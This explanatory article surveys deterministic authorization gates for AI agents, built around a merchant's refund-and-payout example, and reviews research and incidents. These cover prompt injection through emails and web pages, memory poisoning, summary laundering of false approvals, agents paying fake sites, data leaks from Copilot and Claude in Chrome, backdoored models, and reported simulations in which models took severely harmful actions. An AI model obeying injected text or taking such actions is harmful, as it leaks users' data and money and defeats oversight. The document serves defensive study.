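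Sometimes ordinary software loses the source of a statement before a model writes the summary. Coding agents summarize long conversations to free up space in the context. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested the summarizing components of nine such agents by planting a false approval in material the agent would read. Five of the agents convert the conversation to plain text first, and their summaries attributed the approval to the user in 87–100% of tests. The other four keep the speaker of each message in a separate field, and their summaries never attributed the approval to the user. In live trials, one of the first five ran the attacker's command about half the time with the false approval and never in matched trials without it.

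An agent can also copy a false claim from its memory into new notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. All five memory systems tested were susceptible. An agent that retrieves the instruction and acts on it may record what it did, which creates new notes containing the instruction. Deleting the original note would leave those copies behind.

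For systems with several agents, *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats every agent's model as untrusted and requires that each hand-over of work can only narrow the authority that goes with it. If the merchant gives the sorting agent no right to change the payout account, the payments agent can't change it on the sorting agent's behalf, even though it could for the merchant. Trusted software must therefore track whose request the payments agent is carrying out.

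### What happens to the model's judgment

Treating every proposal as untrusted still lets the system use the model's abilities, such as understanding a customer's complaint far better than a list of rules can. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* argues that the model remains "a powerful planner and interface" and loses only the power to authorize. The merchant's agent can still decide whether a customer needs a refund or a replacement, work out the amount and choose the order of the steps. It can also prevent a fraud it recognizes by proposing nothing, because an action happens only if the model proposes it and the gate allows it.

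Better models will make fewer bad proposals, but recent ones still make some. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulation, using an automated tester that tried to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, also newer. The provocation probably makes these rates higher than in ordinary use, and in every harmful run the model had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

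A gate also blocks good exceptions. If the policy caps refunds at 200 dollars and a customer deserves 250, the model may judge the case correctly and still need the merchant to step in. Millstone and colleagues tested their gate on four models working with simulated business software. The share of trials in which protected data leaked or a forbidden change went through fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. However, many of the requests fulfilled without the gate had involved a violation. When they counted only useful work done without a violation, the gate raised completion by 21.8 percentage points.

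## How does a gate decide whether an action may run?

A gate that caps refunds at 200 dollars has to find the amount in each proposal and compare it with the cap. Manish Bhattarai and Minh Vu describe a general form of this procedure, which they call a Command Gate, in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*.

### Propose, decide, execute

The developer first fixes what the agent can ask for. Bhattarai and Vu write the result as a tuple, which is an ordered list of parts:

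F = (A, T, P, σ)

- A is a finite set of action types, such as "issue a refund".
- T is a system of types for the parameters. It might require a refund's amount to be a number.
- P is a set of policy predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false, such as "the amount is at most 200 dollars".
- σ (sigma) is the function that makes the decision.

The function has the form

σ: A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

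The gate takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns either allow or deny. The context consists of facts that trusted software holds, such as the user's identity, the scope of the session and the labels on the data, rather than the text the model reads. The gate is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer, and it doesn't use a language model.

The model can propose only the action types in A. If A contains only refunds, payout changes and reading the inbox, the model can't propose deleting a customer's record. The gate computes σ to decide whether a proposed action may run. If the action is allowed, trusted software executes it by writing the real request, so the model can't add a parameter that the gate hasn't checked.

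Bhattarai and Vu illustrate this with a research assistant whose six actions are retrieving, reading and summarizing documents, writing to memory, sending email and declassifying data. Hidden text in a paper leads the model to propose emailing a secret key to an attacker. The gate denies the email because the key is labeled "confidential" and has not been declassified. This doesn't depend on detecting that the hidden text is an attack, and the gate would allow the same action with harmless contents. However, the decision depends on the label being correct.

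Bhattarai and Vu answer the objection that a finite list of actions is too restrictive by saying that developers can add any legitimate action to it, but not open-ended execution. This exclusion has little effect on a support agent but restricts a coding agent much more, because a coding agent's most useful tool is often a command line that runs whatever the model generates.

They give more weight to the objection that gates are intractably hard to design because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They reply that a gate only enforces rules people have specified. They also state a theorem that no model output can make a correctly built gate run an action that σ denies. Neither point protects a merchant who has specified the wrong rules.

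### Why the proposal has to be a typed call

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly concludes that any consequential action must reach the gate as a typed tool call, with a named function and a separate field for each argument. One line of code can then check whether the number in an "amount" field exceeds a limit of 200. If the model instead proposed "Please refund this customer for the broken lamp," the gate would first need the amount. Ordinary code can't reliably work that out from open-ended language, so the job would go to another language model, which an attacker could also mislead.

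A typed call can still contain a false value. If a customer writes "refund what I paid", the model has to supply the amount, and it may enter 400 instead of 40. The article recommends letting the model extract the value but having the gate check it against the company's records, not against the email. Some judgments, such as whether a message is phishing, have no field the gate can check. For those, the article recommends limiting the consequences by keeping actions reversible and having a person review the larger ones.

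The model also shouldn't fill in every field that the gate reads. In an AWS example, an agent proposes a refund of 450 on order 12345. The gateway takes the function name and arguments from the agent's call, but the user's identity from a login token.

### Which tools, and which calls

Mellafe Zuvic audited three agent toolkits. By default, all three set in advance which tools an agent has (capability gating), but none checked whether each call may run with its particular arguments (per-call authorization).

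*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for an attack that uses the expected tool and changes only the recipient or another sensitive argument. A list of permitted tools can't stop this attack, because the tool is on the list. Type checks don't catch it either, since a stranger's account number is as well formed as the intended recipient's.

Capability gating is still worth having, but it is coarse. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) tested a defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest. The defence either removed a tool entirely, which stopped legitimate work, or left it available with any arguments.

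The problem grows as the agent's work becomes more varied. O'Reilly gives the example of a coding agent that summarizes a file, writes code, runs it and queries company data in a single session. No single set of standing permissions suits all four jobs. The article proposes that the agent request a narrow permission for each action and lose it as soon as the action is done, so that it holds no dangerous permissions in advance.

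### ScopeGate's checks

Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, is a small example of per-call authorization. The operator, meaning the business that runs the agent, writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and the limits on each. ScopeGate makes its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

1. The policy must list the tool. This catches misspelled names and tools that the model has discovered for itself.
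2. For each argument that the policy restricts, the value must be in the permitted set.
3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number from zero up to a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key for this tool, trusted software must have supplied one.
5. ScopeGate allows a call that has passed every check that applies to it. It denies all others, a rule known as default deny.

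If an error occurs at any point, ScopeGate denies the call.

An idempotency key is a label that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it when the key appears again, so the same refund doesn't go out twice. Agents need this protection because a model may propose the same refund again after a lost connection or while stuck in a loop.

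ScopeGate checks only that a refund call has a key, and the payment service uses that key to recognize repeats. This works only if the repeated call carries the same key as the original. If the merchant's software creates a new key for every proposal, the payment service will treat a repeat as a new refund. Building the key from the order number would solve that, but it would also block a genuine second refund on the same order.

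Default deny also has a gap, because ScopeGate checks only the arguments that the policy restricts. If the merchant lists `update_payout_account` in the policy but forgets to restrict the account, the gate will accept any account.

### The merchant's proposals at the gate

The merchant's policy might look like this, with invented figures. The agent may read the inbox. It may issue refunds of up to 200 dollars, with an idempotency key. It may set the payout account only to an account in a verified set, which contains the merchant's current account and no other. ScopeGate would then decide as follows:

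| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 40 dollars for a lamp, with a key | Allow | Passes every check |
| Refund 450 dollars for a sofa, with a key | Deny | Above the money ceiling |
| Change the payout account to the stranger's | Deny | Account not in the verified set |
| Refund 40 dollars for a lamp, without a key | Deny | No idempotency key |
| Delete a customer's record | Deny | Tool not listed |

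The payout change passes the tool check because the merchant has listed that function. ScopeGate then rejects it because the stranger's account isn't in the verified set. ScopeGate doesn't consider the email that led to the proposal, so better wording wouldn't have helped the stranger.

The merchant's own new bank account would fail the same check. When the merchant changes banks, someone has to add the new account to the verified set by a route the agent can't use. Until then, the agent can only set the payout account to the one already in use.

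If the sofa refund is genuine, the merchant has to pay it by hand. To reject fewer genuine requests, a policy can send some actions to a person for review. In O'Reilly's example of an agent that approves invoices, the gate rejects invoices above 50,000 dollars and sends those between 10,000 and 50,000 to a person. The merchant could likewise review refunds between 200 and 500 dollars.

ScopeGate hasn't checked that the lamp was broken or that it cost 40 dollars. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built gates that can check facts like the price because they read the current database as well as the call. They tested the gates on an airline's booking agent. Before a cancellation runs, a gate looks up the reservation and checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. A similar gate could compare each refund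 with the price on the order, but no database lookup would show whether the lamp arrived broken.

### Strange values, missing facts and errors

An early prototype of ScopeGate had a bug in its money check, which denied a call if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers use a special value called "not a number", or NaN, for results such as zero divided by zero. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any number. The test "is NaN greater than 200?" was therefore false, so the prototype let the call through.

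Mellafe Zuvic found the bug by testing deliberately awkward inputs. The fix replaced "deny if amount > ceiling" with "allow only if the amount is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling". The two tests agree on ordinary positive amounts. The old test let NaN through because "NaN > 200" is false, but the new one rejects it because "NaN ≤ 200" is also false. The new test also rejects negative amounts and infinities. The corrected gate rejects the values "true" and "false" too, which some programming languages treat as 1 and 0.

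Missing facts cause a similar problem. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) distinguish prohibitions from preconditions in *NOMOS*, a system that turns a company's written policy into gate rules. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until some condition holds. Suppose the merchant wants no refunds for customers under investigation for fraud, and the fraud record fails to load. The prohibition "no refund while the customer is under investigation" lets the refund through, because nothing shows an investigation. The precondition "no refund until the customer is cleared" blocks it. Yu, Kim and Choi therefore prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization.

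Designers disagree about what should happen when the gate fails. ScopeGate denies the call, whereas the gates that Reddy and colleagues built record the error and allow it, so that a bug in the gate doesn't block legitimate work. Allowing the call is defensible in their setting, where the aim was to catch an honest model's mistakes. It is dangerous against an attacker, who could get past the check with any input that crashes it. If the gate denies calls on error, though, a fault can stop every refund until somebody repairs it. The merchant should readily accept such a delay for changes of payout account.

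### Fixed rules from the operator

The simplest approach is for the operator to write the policy. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, a language for authorization rules, that allows only a user called John to process refunds, and only refunds of "$500 or less". Once written, the policy applies to every task. A customer's email can't change it, and the operator can test it before the agent handles any mail.

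Even a rule this short is easy to get wrong. The Cedar code in AWS's example permits a refund if the amount is less than 500, so it rejects one of exactly $500, which the stated rule allows. One of the four gates in Reddy and colleagues' study was much worse. It had a precision of 5%, so about 19 in 20 of its rejections were mistaken.

Fixed rules also go out of date. O'Reilly reports that researchers at the security company Noma showed in 2025 that an attacker could get customer data out of Salesforce's agent platform. The platform's list of trusted web domains included one that had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars. Because the domain was still on the list, the rules allowed data to be sent there.

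Rules can also be too broad. A refund ceiling that has to suit every customer still allows false refunds below it. A company may also have many pages of policy to turn into rules, which makes it tempting to use a language model. NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues, does this once, before deployment. A model proposes rules from the written policy, and ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work with the available tools.

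In a test on a retailer's policy, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so every tool would have stayed blocked. The checking code looks for this kind of deadlock, among other defects. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for the retailer.

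Those checks can't detect whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which agents should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by running the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successfully completed tasks.

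A replay of this kind is good at finding rules that are too strict, but it doesn't reveal rules that are too loose, because they block nothing. In one attack test, an injected calendar entry went through because the model had written a weaker rule than the policy required.

### Rules from the user's request

A rule for a single task can be much tighter than one for the whole business. If the merchant says "refund 40 dollars on order 1042", a gate could allow only that refund. Each request needs its own rule, and in practice a model writes it, which breaks Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in the policy. The usual justification is that if the model writes the rules before the agent has read any outside content, no email or web page can influence them.

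ClawGuard (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *CLAWGUARD*) combines such rules with fixed base rules that always apply. The base rules block, for example, access to stored passwords and keys. Before the first tool call, the agent's model reads the user's request and lists the tools, files and web domains the task needs. The user can edit the list before it takes effect.

From then on, ClawGuard compares every call with both sets of rules. It blocks anything on a forbidden list and allows anything on a permitted one. If something is on neither list, the agent pauses while the user decides, and ClawGuard blocks the call if no answer arrives in time. It treats disguised shell commands the same way, because pattern matching might misread them. When a call involves several things, such as a command and a file, ClawGuard applies the strictest verdict.

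Zhao and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize blog posts from one site and save the result in a reports folder. The task rules permit that site and folder but forbid shell commands. One post contains an injection that leads the model to propose a command to send out the user's private login key. The command violates a task rule and the key's location violates a base rule, so either rule alone would have stopped the command.

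The quality of ClawGuard's rules depends on the model that writes them. In tests on suspicious add-ons from a public repository, most of the remaining failures came from weaker models. Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures partly to imprecise rules, which treated some malicious actions as part of the task.

ToolFence goes further in controlling arguments. A separate model reads the user's request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed. It never sees the descriptions that outside companies write for their tools, so tool poisoning can't influence the policy. It then writes permissions, each of which names a tool, a number of uses and a source for every argument:

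- A fixed argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived argument must match what a particular tool returned during this session.
- A free argument can take any value, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

If the user asks to pay 100 dollars to BillPay, the permission covers one payment of that amount to BillPay. A payment to anyone else fails, and so does a second payment to BillPay. ToolFence reserves the single use before the payment runs. If the connection drops and it is unclear whether the money went out, the use stays reserved. This lets ToolFence refuse a repeated payment by itself, whereas ScopeGate relies on the payment service to do so.

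Derived arguments partly protect the request "pay the invoice in the supplier's email". The permission can require the account number to come from that email, so the gate rejects an account number from any other message. But if an attacker has altered the invoice itself, the attacker's account number passes. In one experiment, Li and colleagues traced all five wrongly accepted calls to a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking where the number came from couldn't catch this because the user had supplied it.

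Users also leave steps out of their requests. A user who asks the agent to send a colleague a file may not mention that the agent must search for it first. If no permission covers a call, ToolFence has another isolated model review it, and that model may add a permission. Without this reviewer, agents under attack in one test completed fewer tasks than they did with no gate. But the reviewer also gives attackers a second model to mislead. Li and colleagues report that an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a malicious step look necessary, and the reviewer may then grant too broad a permission.

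### Rules that change during the task

Some requests give a model almost no information for writing rules. In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email, and nobody can know which tools the agent will need until it has read the email. Progent therefore lets a model revise the policy as the agent works.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool under stated conditions. One rule might be "allow a message if the recipient is alice". The gate checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

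The danger is in the updates, because the model that drafts them reads tool results, which an attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile results could lead Progent to relax its limits. Progent's current version guards against this with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions lies inside another. The solver compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P and tests whether

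Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P)

where Allowed(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows. If the old policy already allowed everything that the new one allows, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

In the example, the policy at first allows only a search for the colleague's email. In that email, the colleague asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes an expansion that adds the tools for this. After the agent looks up the account name, the model narrows the policy to allow Slack posts only to that recipient. Later, another message contains an injection requesting a copy of the inbox. If the injection leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver marks the change as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

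The solver can't distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one, because both begin with a request for more tools in a message. An approver therefore makes the decision, and the operator can set it to accept everything, refuse everything, follow rules for particular tools or ask a person. Only 6% of updates in Shi and colleagues' tests were expansions, so asking a person needn't be a heavy burden. However, their main tests accept every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the solver's finding has no effect on what the agent may do.

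A rule written from the user's request can't restrict details that the request leaves out. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on simulated banking tasks, most of the attacks that still succeeded involved two requests to pay a bill, one of them "like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so Progent allowed payments to the attacker's account. NOMOS blocked those payments with a rule from the bank's written policy, which allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. The same rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

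Progent can combine both kinds of rule, because it lets operators set fixed prohibitions that no update can override. Suppose the merchant asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail. The message from the customer with the broken lamp leads the model to request permission to issue a refund, and the stranger's message leads it to request permission to change the payout account. A tired merchant might approve both. If a fixed rule forbids payouts to unverified accounts, the second approval does no harm.

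## Do agents in use have such gates, and how are they attacked?

A developer who builds an agent with a popular toolkit usually has to add a gate separately. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three general-purpose agent toolkits (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The audit covered only whether fixed code checks the argument values after the model produces a tool call and before the call runs, and denies the call if the check fails.

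### What the toolkits check by default

All three restrict which tools an agent has, but none authorizes the argument values passed to those tools by default. The audit covers specific commits (exact snapshots of a program's code), so anyone can repeat it on the same code.

| Toolkit | Code audited | Default restrictions | Values it doesn't authorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | Tool names, and usually the form of the arguments | All argument values |
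| LlamaIndex | Version 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | Tool names | All argument values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | A list of permitted actions, and the scope of the access key | Amounts, customers, prices and other payment details |

LangChain looks up the function the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the function. Developers can attach callbacks, which is code that runs alongside each call, to observe calls, but they can't rely on callbacks to stop one. LangChain also offers a component that asks a person for approval, but the developer has to connect it. In LlamaIndex, a model that names a nonexistent tool gets a "not found" result and the software raises no security alert, so a merchant would get no warning that an agent under attack was trying out tool names.

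The gap matters most in Stripe's toolkit because it handles money. For any permitted action, the toolkit forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. Stripe also runs a remote server for agents, which may make its own checks, but the audit couldn't cover them because the server's code is private.

Mellafe Zuvic's audit describes all of this as a documented design choice and doesn't report it as a vulnerability. The design makes the integrator (the developer who builds an agent from the toolkit) responsible for checking every call. That is reasonable up to a point, since LangChain's developers can't know which bank accounts belong to a merchant. But a toolkit could refuse to run a payment tool until the integrator supplied a policy, and none of the audited versions did this by default. Later releases may differ.

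### Where to install a gate

A gate can run inside the agent's program, in a local proxy or in a central gateway, but Mellafe Zuvic tested only the first. All three positions protect equally well if every call goes through the gate, but in practice each makes some calls easy to miss.

A gate inside the program receives the function name and the separate arguments before they become a network request. It can also look up which user the agent is working for. However, it checks only the calls the program passes to it. If the agent can run shell commands, a command might contact the payment service directly or alter the gate's files.

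A local proxy is a separate process on the same machine that relays the agent's traffic, so a fault in the agent's code is less likely to disable it. But the proxy covers only the connections that the developer has routed through it, so it cannot stop the agent from deleting a local file, which requires no connection.

A central gateway lets a company apply one policy to all its agents, which helps when different teams use different toolkits. But it doesn't cover local actions, and an agent on an employee's laptop may have another route to the internet. Requests may also reach the gateway without the user's identity or task unless trusted software adds them. One advantage over the other positions is that the company can keep the payment credentials only at the gateway, so a call that goes around it reaches the payment service without a valid key and fails.

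### Aegis, a gate for existing agents

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that developers can add to an existing agent with two lines of code. It works with 14 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. Code inside the agent's program intercepts each tool call and holds it while a separate service decides whether to allow it.

Aegis extracts all the text in the call's arguments, however deeply nested. It searches this text for 22 patterns, such as signs of SQL injection or the names of files that hold passwords, and then applies the operator's policies. It can allow the call, block it, or pause the agent for up to five minutes so a person can review the call. Aegis signs every record in its log and links it to the previous one, so anyone checking the log can detect changes.

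In the developers' tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common form of SQL injection. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the second or more a model typically takes to respond. But the attacks used known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new ones.

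The stranger's payout change would probably get past the patterns. The call contains a function name and a well-formed account number, and nothing in it looks like a database attack or a stolen password. To block it, the merchant would have to write a policy listing the permitted accounts. Aegis offers a language model to help write such policies, but Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in the policy would rule that out.

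Aegis also can't check calls that bypass the code it adds to the agent's program. If the merchant has a second script that calls the payment service directly, Aegis never receives those calls.

### EchoLeak and the fake payment sites

Most of the attacks on real products that became public in 2025 and 2026 were demonstrations by researchers. An early example is EchoLeak, a June 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Hive Security describes it as the first zero-click prompt injection demonstrated in a production AI system, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything. The injection arrived in an email and was designed to send out data that Copilot could read. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

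A gate would have had no tool call to deny in EchoLeak, because the data left through Copilot's written answer. An answer can leak data if it includes the address of an image, since the software that displays the answer contacts that address to fetch the picture. If Copilot had needed to call an email tool, a gate could have denied an unlisted recipient.

The remedy is a rule that limits which addresses the display software may contact. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* cites the blocking of image addresses in Copilot as an example of a "hard boundary", a technical restriction that makes an action impossible. The security company Zenity, whose work the article covers, says such limits reliably stop some attacks but reduce functionality, and that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure.

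Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (July 2026, "AI Agents Are Getting Phished") reports on websites that real attackers used to target AI agents. One campaign used a site that posed as documentation for a programming tool. Hidden text presented a small payment, by card (three dollars) or in cryptocurrency, as a routine step towards getting an access key.

To test this, Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, and gave it no spending limit and no real money. Zscaler reports that 4 of the 26 models tested made the payment. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but the amounts were larger than the site asked for and may have come from earlier frauds. Zscaler did not confirm a payment by any agent in use.

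A per-call check against a list of approved payees would have denied these payments. A spending ceiling would have been the wrong rule, because three dollars is below almost any ceiling a business would set. Removing the payment tool from an agent whose job is to write code would also have worked.

The other campaign, which sought no payment, used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told agents to present the site as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake, each under different conditions, but no model did when it also had the real site's content. An agent makes no tool call when it recommends a fake site, so a gate could help only if the agent later tried to log in or pay there.

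### Four findings in ten days

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four pieces of research from July 2026, on a browser agent, an agent's memory, a tampered model and the connectors that link assistants to other services.

Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser as Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, could fake a user's click and start a task, such as reading the user's Gmail or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that the flaw was still in the version current in mid-July, eight releases after Manifold reported it. Anthropic had closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem.

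In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks. This capability gating helped because a malicious extension could no longer give Claude instructions of its own. Checking argument values would have added little, since reading the inbox was a permitted task with ordinary arguments. Nothing checked whether the user had really clicked. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but users could turn that approval off. Manifold rated the later flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step and 9.6 without it.

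Manifold also found that the extension decides whether to skip approvals by reading an input that a future flaw might expose to attackers. Anthropic replied that only the extension sets this input, for tasks the user has chosen to run unattended. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof would also cover any setting that turns the monitor off.

In August, Zenity demonstrated an attack on Claude in Chrome that worked even in the mode in which the assistant asks before acting. Notebookcheck reports that one prepared email, together with an ordinary request to summarize the inbox, led the assistant to leak the contents of the victim's Gmail account and share their entire Google Drive with the attacker. A gate could easily forbid sharing a drive with a stranger if the proposal had a field for the recipient. But a browser agent can share files by clicking on a web page, and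 the gate may then receive only the position of the click.

The memory research showed that a single email could plant a false memory in an agent that saves notes between sessions. The Next Web reports that the agent saved the attacker's instructions in more than half of cases, without warning the user.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted this kind of attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. They trained a model to write the emails and tested them on invented users in isolated environments. The attack met all three conditions in 87.5% of 56 cases against the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five kinds of simple handwritten attack never met all three conditions against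 either model, so testing only those would have made both agents look safe.

Those rates are for agents that check the inbox on a schedule, with no user present. When a user asked OpenClaw to check the mail, the rate was 75%. It fell to 1.8% when the user also told the agent to report what it had done, mostly because the reply then revealed the attack. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of those cases, and somebody would have had to read the reply and delete the memory.

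Saving a memory often involves a tool call, such as an edit to a notes file, so a gate can deny the call or hold it for the user to approve. But the form of the call doesn't show whether the memory is true. Zhang and colleagues recommend that agents ask users to confirm sensitive memories and record where the content came from.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported a growing trend of memory poisoning attacks used for marketing, and warned that "Summarize with AI" buttons might be secretly influencing what assistants recommend. A gate could check the action that saves the memory, but not the biased recommendation, which reaches the user as text.

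A team at the security company Semgrep altered a freely downloadable model so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole, and the model needed no incoming message to do so. The alteration took about an hour, less than £75 and only ten tainted training examples. A gate would let a coding agent save that code, because saving code is the agent's job. David Kaplan of the security firm Origin altered a model to steal data through an email tool. That theft requires a tool call, which a gate could deny if the recipient is not on a list of permitted recipients.

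PromptArmor surveyed 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, without attacking them, and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Their providers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which influence when a model uses a tool. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. Four of the 24 can destroy data, which none of the original 8 could do.

A gate that denies unlisted tools would block such additions until somebody approved them. If a merchant's policy had permitted everything in the Dropbox connector, the agent would have gained the power to destroy data without the merchant deciding to grant it. The survey also found that about two in five Claude connectors call other AI services. A gate in the merchant's program can check what the agent sends to a connector, but not where the connector sends it next.

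### How often attackers try

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a partial measure of how common real attempts are outside demonstrations, based on prompts the security company observes. Detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. Check Point interprets this as growth in indirect injection, because malicious text in documents and in attacks on agents tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat.

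Length is an indirect sign, and two months is a short period. The figure also includes malicious text whether or not a model followed it, so it doesn't measure how many agents proposed or carried out a harmful action.

Check Point Research documents serious harm involving agents, but the attacker was the agent's user. In a breach of Mexican government agencies, the attacker wrote hacking instructions into a configuration file that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. A gate protects the people who set its policy, and here the attacker ran the agent, so the agencies had to depend on their own systems' defences.

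### Advice from security practitioners

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the top vulnerability in applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a June talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at Pillar Security. Fogel called for relying less on prevention alone and more on limiting what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. The recommended measures include monitoring that runs as fast as the agents do, automatic ways to stop them, and credentials that expire quickly.

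Fogel also warned about lists of permitted commands, which made some attacks easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved. In other attacks, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox that was supposed to contain it. Per-call authorization and a policy that the model can't edit are meant to prevent these failures.

Fogel cited Willison's "lethal trifecta" as a way to decide which agents need the most care: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's "Rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these in any session that doesn't require human approval. The merchant's agent has all three if it can read customer records, open strangers' emails and send replies. Under the rule, the merchant would have to approve the agent's actions or remove one of those abilities.

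Fogel thinks both ideas help limit damage but are not complete defences, because researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the three properties. For example, stealing the merchant's payouts requires only a stranger's email and a tool that changes the account. Cutting off the agent's access to customer records would therefore satisfy the rule but would not prevent the theft.

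## Should the gate consider where a proposal came from?

Complete mediation requires a gate to check every proposal, but it doesn't specify what information the check should use. A source-blind gate decides based on the call and fixed facts such as a refund ceiling, so the same call gets the same decision regardless of what prompted it. A provenance-aware gate also uses information about which sources shaped the call, so its decision can depend on what the model had read.

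Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate does not consider where a proposal came from. Suppose the merchant types "refund 150 dollars on order 1042" and the model proposes that refund. ScopeGate allows it because 150 dollars is below the ceiling of 200. It would also allow the identical call if the merchant had not asked for it and the model proposed it because of an email from a stranger who is owed nothing. A gate that considers the source of a proposal can allow the merchant's refund and stop the stranger's.

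Legitimate refunds also begin with emails from people the merchant has never met, so a gate that stops every call that traces back to a stranger's email will stop the refund for the broken lamp too. Most of the designs below are meant to avoid this.

### Biba's integrity rule

The usual starting point is a rule that K. J. Biba developed in the 1970s for US military computers. Military security rules mostly concerned who could read secrets, but Biba wanted to stop people from corrupting important data. His rule gives every program and piece of data an integrity level, which indicates how far others can rely on it. A program that reads data with a lower level drops to that level, and no program may alter anything above its own level.

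Narisetty and colleagues apply this to agents. An agent that reads untrusted text drops to a lower level, and at that level it may not take high-integrity actions. Lecture slides from Purdue University write the drop as a minimum: after a program s reads an object o, the program's level becomes min(i(s), i(o)). For an agent that has read n texts, the rule is

Level = min(L₀, L₁, …, Lₙ)

Allow(a) only if Level ≥ R(a)

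where L₀ is the level of the user's request, L₁ to Lₙ are the levels of the texts, and R(a) is the level that action a requires.

Suppose the merchant's instructions have level 2, mail from known suppliers level 1 and all other mail level 0. Reading the inbox requires level 0, issuing a refund level 1 and changing the payout account level 2. The agent starts at level 2. Reading a supplier's email lowers it to level 1, so it can still issue refunds but can't change the payout account. Reading an email from an unknown sender lowers it to level 0, whatever the email says, and from then on the agent can only read the inbox.

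The two kinds of gate make different mistakes:

| Proposal | What led to it | Source-blind gate | Biba's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 150 dollars | The merchant's request | Allow | Allow |
| Refund 150 dollars | A fraudulent email | Allow | Deny |
| Refund 150 dollars | A genuine complaint | Allow | Deny |
| Change the payout account to an unlisted one | The merchant's request, which the model misread | Deny | Allow |

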